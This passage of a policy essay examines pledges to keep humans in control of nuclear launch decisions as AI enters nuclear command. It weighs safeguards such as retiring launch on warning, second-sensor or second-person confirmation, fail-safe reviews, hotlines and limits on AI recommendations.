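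The closest thing to a Russian pledge came in December 2024, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, gave an interview to a military newspaper. In Su and colleagues' translation, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI his forces were introducing for some routine tasks was not yet "fully studied and worked out". He was judging the technology of the time and did not promise to keep a person in charge once it improves. A missile commander also does not set national policy. Su and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that Russia had no clear official position.

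They put India in the same group, but India has since taken a position. On 19 October 2026 Manish Tewari, an Indian member of Parliament, told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). His statement is about as narrow as the Biden–Xi statement.

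Pakistan does not seem to have made its own statement about AI in nuclear command, but it endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul. This non-binding document uses the wording of the 2022 paper. Pakistan has therefore accepted broader language than India or China, though only by endorsing a document that other governments also helped draft. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea's law provides for "automatic" retaliation. By a strict count, then, six of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control: the United States, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan.

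### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Some accounts give 115 to 8, which was the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee a month earlier. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, with China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

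The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

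France, Britain and the United States had already promised much of this in 2022, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Russia's vote doesn't show that either. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the resolution did not address what is specific to controlling nuclear weapons. The Swiss delegate added that one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

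Some states without nuclear weapons object to promises of human control because such promises might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the resolution but explained that its vote was not a licence for any use of nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that doubts about the principle of human control led the United States to leave it out of a 2023 declaration on military AI, when Washington was seeking other countries' support.

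### What governments agreed in 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus document. That month, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. After they met again in September, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control", and the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has any means of enforcement or verification.

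In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would forbid the automatic guns that many warships use against missiles, which neither president can have intended. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough.

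The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control in December, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

### Four minutes and one recommendation

Suppose a president has four minutes to respond to a warning. A language model has summarized the satellite data and intelligence reports on one page, which lists 40 incoming missiles and recommends striking the enemy's silos. An officer reads the page aloud, the president agrees, and the missile crews turn their launch keys.

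This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and India's principle, because a human made the decision, and the clause in section 1638, because the crews had to act. The 2022 paper is harder to apply. The page was surely critical to informing the decision, so somebody had to be involved in producing it, but it is unclear what counts as involvement. The promise means very little unless involvement requires more than reading the page aloud, such as having an analyst check the evidence behind it. Su and colleagues found that states have yet to say which actions must stay under human control.

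The promises also do not specify which human must make the decision. A general with pre-delegated authority would qualify, as would the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker. A leader who switched on an automatic system and died before it fired could be said to have made the decision in advance. That case is harder to reconcile with Section 1638, which requires human action when the order is carried out.

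None of the promises sets a minimum time for a decision. The General Assembly resolution lists "shortened action and response windows" as a danger, but it doesn't specify how long a window should be. The promises also don't entitle the president to see evidence that the model hasn't already processed. If the model misread the satellite data, he could spend all four minutes questioning it without getting any new evidence.

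The president could legally refuse to launch, whatever a machine recommended. Launch crews have much less freedom, since the air force trains them to turn their keys when a valid order arrives. Their "positive human actions" would therefore stop a malfunctioning machine that tried to launch without an order, but probably wouldn't stop a president whom a machine had misled.

Diplomats discussing autonomous conventional weapons have been more specific. A 2024 report by the UN secretary-general, which Su and colleagues summarize, lists what states think the human operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and the situation, the ability to exercise judgement, and the power to change the mission or switch the weapon off. The president in the example has too little information and cannot recall the missiles. But even for conventional weapons, Russia calls any discussion of "meaningful"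 control inappropriate, and Britain says the human role will vary with the circumstances.

According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same term to justify different amounts of automation. A useful definition would have to include a minimum time for a person to decide and at least one source of evidence that had not passed through the automated system. A government that plans to launch on warning cannot promise a minimum time, because the time available depends on how long the enemy's missiles take to arrive.

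### Would a leader want an automatic launch?

Leaders may have found it easy to promise human control because they had no wish to give it up. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine. Voters would punish a democratic leader who tried, and an authoritarian leader is even less likely to share power. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch.

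The armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. They use AI to find and attack moving targets quickly in a conventional war, whereas most nuclear targets are large, fixed places that planners chose long ago. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related work, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but the study covers only published requests, and a government would probably keep work on nuclear decisions secret.

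The argument is persuasive when a leader expects to be alive to make the decision. It is weaker for retaliation after the leader's death, because he gives up nothing during his lifetime by automating it. The chief of the Soviet General Staff rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter, which supports the point about military self-interest, but a senior party official had already approved the design.

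AI Frontiers also argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The greater danger is that a president with four minutes may not have formed a judgement of his own. AI Frontiers does warn that weapons which glide and manoeuvre could cut the decision window from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. O'Brien argued that Russia's Avangard glider gives more time, because it is slower than an ordinary warhead. Both may be partly right. Satellites should detect the rocket that launches a glider as soon as they would any other rocket, but the ground radars that confirm the attack would see the glider later than an ordinary warhead because it flies lower.

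### Retiring launch on warning

Giving up launch on warning would add the most time. The president would wait until nuclear weapons had exploded before ordering any reply, and could then take hours or days. A false alarm would do little harm, because no explosion would follow to prompt a reply.

Opponents say this would invite an attack on the land-based missiles (ICBMs). The United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in 2024, roughly 400 of them on ICBMs. Planners usually assume two warheads for each silo, so Russia would have to use about 800 of its 1,710 deployed warheads to destroy the ICBMs. That would be a poor trade for Russia, since the American submarines at sea would survive. The opponents' better argument is that an attack might also destroy the president's means of giving orders. The remedy is a command system that can survive an attack, which the United States needs anyway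 in case the warning fails.

Countries that depend more on land-based missiles would give up more. Su and colleagues think states are more committed to launch on warning than before. They quote Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese colonel, who wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. Some analysts think India is building the same capability, although India has sponsored a UN resolution against hair-trigger alerts since 1998.

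Nobody outside a government can verify that it has dropped launch on warning from its plans, but inspectors could verify a physical change, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. Opponents of separate storage reply that both sides would rush to put the warheads back in a crisis, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. Inspections would also need a new agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

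Verification matters less if a government only wants to protect itself from its own mistakes. The United States could stop planning to launch on warning whether or not Russia did the same, because its submarines would still deter Russia. It would need to verify Russia's plans only if it also wanted protection from Russian mistakes.

### Confirmation by a second sensor or a second person

A government that keeps launch on warning could still forbid a launch until two independent kinds of sensor had detected the attack. American policy already assumes warning from several sensors, but the president can order a launch before the radars report. The radars should detect a Russian ICBM at about the time he begins to deliberate, so waiting for them would add little delay.

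A strict rule would have a greater drawback if the enemy could destroy the radars first, because it would then prevent any launch on warning. An exception for destroyed radars would keep such a launch possible but weaken the rule, because a radar that has broken down or been hacked may look much like one that an enemy has bombed. I think the strict rule is better for a country with submarines at sea, because that country can wait before it responds.

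A rival could not check that such a rule existed, but it could share data from its own sensors. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. Neither side would have trusted the other's data during a real attack, but if such a centre had existed in 1995, the Russian radar crews would have had the American and Norwegian launch plans.

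Requiring a second person's consent would protect the freedom to refuse. India gives a political council the authority to use nuclear weapons, while in the United States the president decides alone. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, when the country is not under attack, the defense secretary should certify that a launch order is genuine and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. Their proposal would not help in the four-minute case, where the president believes an attack has begun.

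Extending the rule to every launch would let an enemy block retaliation by killing either of two people. A narrower rule could require the second person's consent only until a nuclear weapon had exploded on the country's territory. Killing the second person would then prevent a launch on warning, but not retaliation after an explosion.

Requiring a second person's consent works only if that person has a reason to disagree. If two people would each accept a mistaken recommendation 90 per cent of the time and judged it independently, both would accept it 81 per cent of the time, only a small improvement. If they read the same machine-written page, the figure would be closer to 90 per cent. The second person would be more useful with a direct line to the radar operators. Other governments could read a consent law, but they couldn't tell whether a president could get round it.

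### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent inspection of a country's nuclear forces and their supporting systems to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by misjudgement or without authority. The United States conducted one at the end of the Cold War and began another in 2022. A review in the 1970s might have revealed that NORAD's line-checking messages had the same format as real warnings.

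Fail-safe reviews have traditionally assumed that systems behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central to the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI together with its operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. A review could put officers through the four-minute example with a mistaken recommendation and count how many accept it.

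Reviews weaken deterrence very little, though a leaked report would show an enemy where to attack. A review lengthens the pause only if the government acts on its findings. A rival could see that a review had taken place, but could not read a secret report or check that the government had fixed the faults. Governments could compare their review methods without revealing their weaknesses.

### Hotlines

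A hotline lets a leader ask the other side what is happening. Sceptics object that an attacker would use it to lie, and a denial alone is little help because an innocent government would also deny attacking. The answer is more useful if the leader can check it. For example, if the other side says it launched one research rocket that will turn north in two minutes, radar can confirm or refute this in time.

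Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed on the purpose of their new AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. Jiang wants a separate military line because automated cyberattacks could escalate too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

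A hotline hardly weakens deterrence, although a leader who waits for an answer might lose the chance to launch on warning. Each side can check that the line works by testing it regularly, but neither can be sure that the other will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after shooting down a Chinese balloon, the United States asked for a call between defence ministers, and China refused.

### Limits on AI in warning and advice

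The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to analyse large streams of data. War on the Rocks (2026) interviewed the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who thought that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other military uses. Both statements can be true if the command mostly uses AI to sort information. A total ban would remove tools that officers already rely on, and some of those tools may give the president more time.

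A more practical limit would allow software to detect launches and show where sensors disagree, but forbid it to recommend a nuclear strike. Officers would also have to keep access to the original readings. In the four-minute example, the president would hear that the satellites had detected 40 missiles and the radars none, and his advisers would have to make any recommendation themselves. They might recommend the same strike, but he could ask them why, and they would be accountable for their advice.

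Opponents fear that a rival without this limit would understand an attack faster, or that officers working without AI would miss a cruise missile among thousands of other radar tracks. The second fear is more serious, but it is a reason to use AI for detection, which the limit would allow. A rival that got AI recommendations sooner would gain much less, since American submarines could still retaliate.

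This limit would be the hardest to verify. A government could change the software after an inspection, as with autonomous boats, and officers could consult a chatbot on an ordinary laptop. Each government would have to adopt the rule for its own protection, without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

Sisson and Jiang propose another rule, that AI must never attack the other side's nuclear command systems on its own. Outsiders might notice a breach of this rule more easily. If a president's warning screens suddenly went dark, he might think a nuclear attack had begun. His technicians could perhaps find the intruding program within hours, but they might never learn whether a person had ordered the cyberattack.
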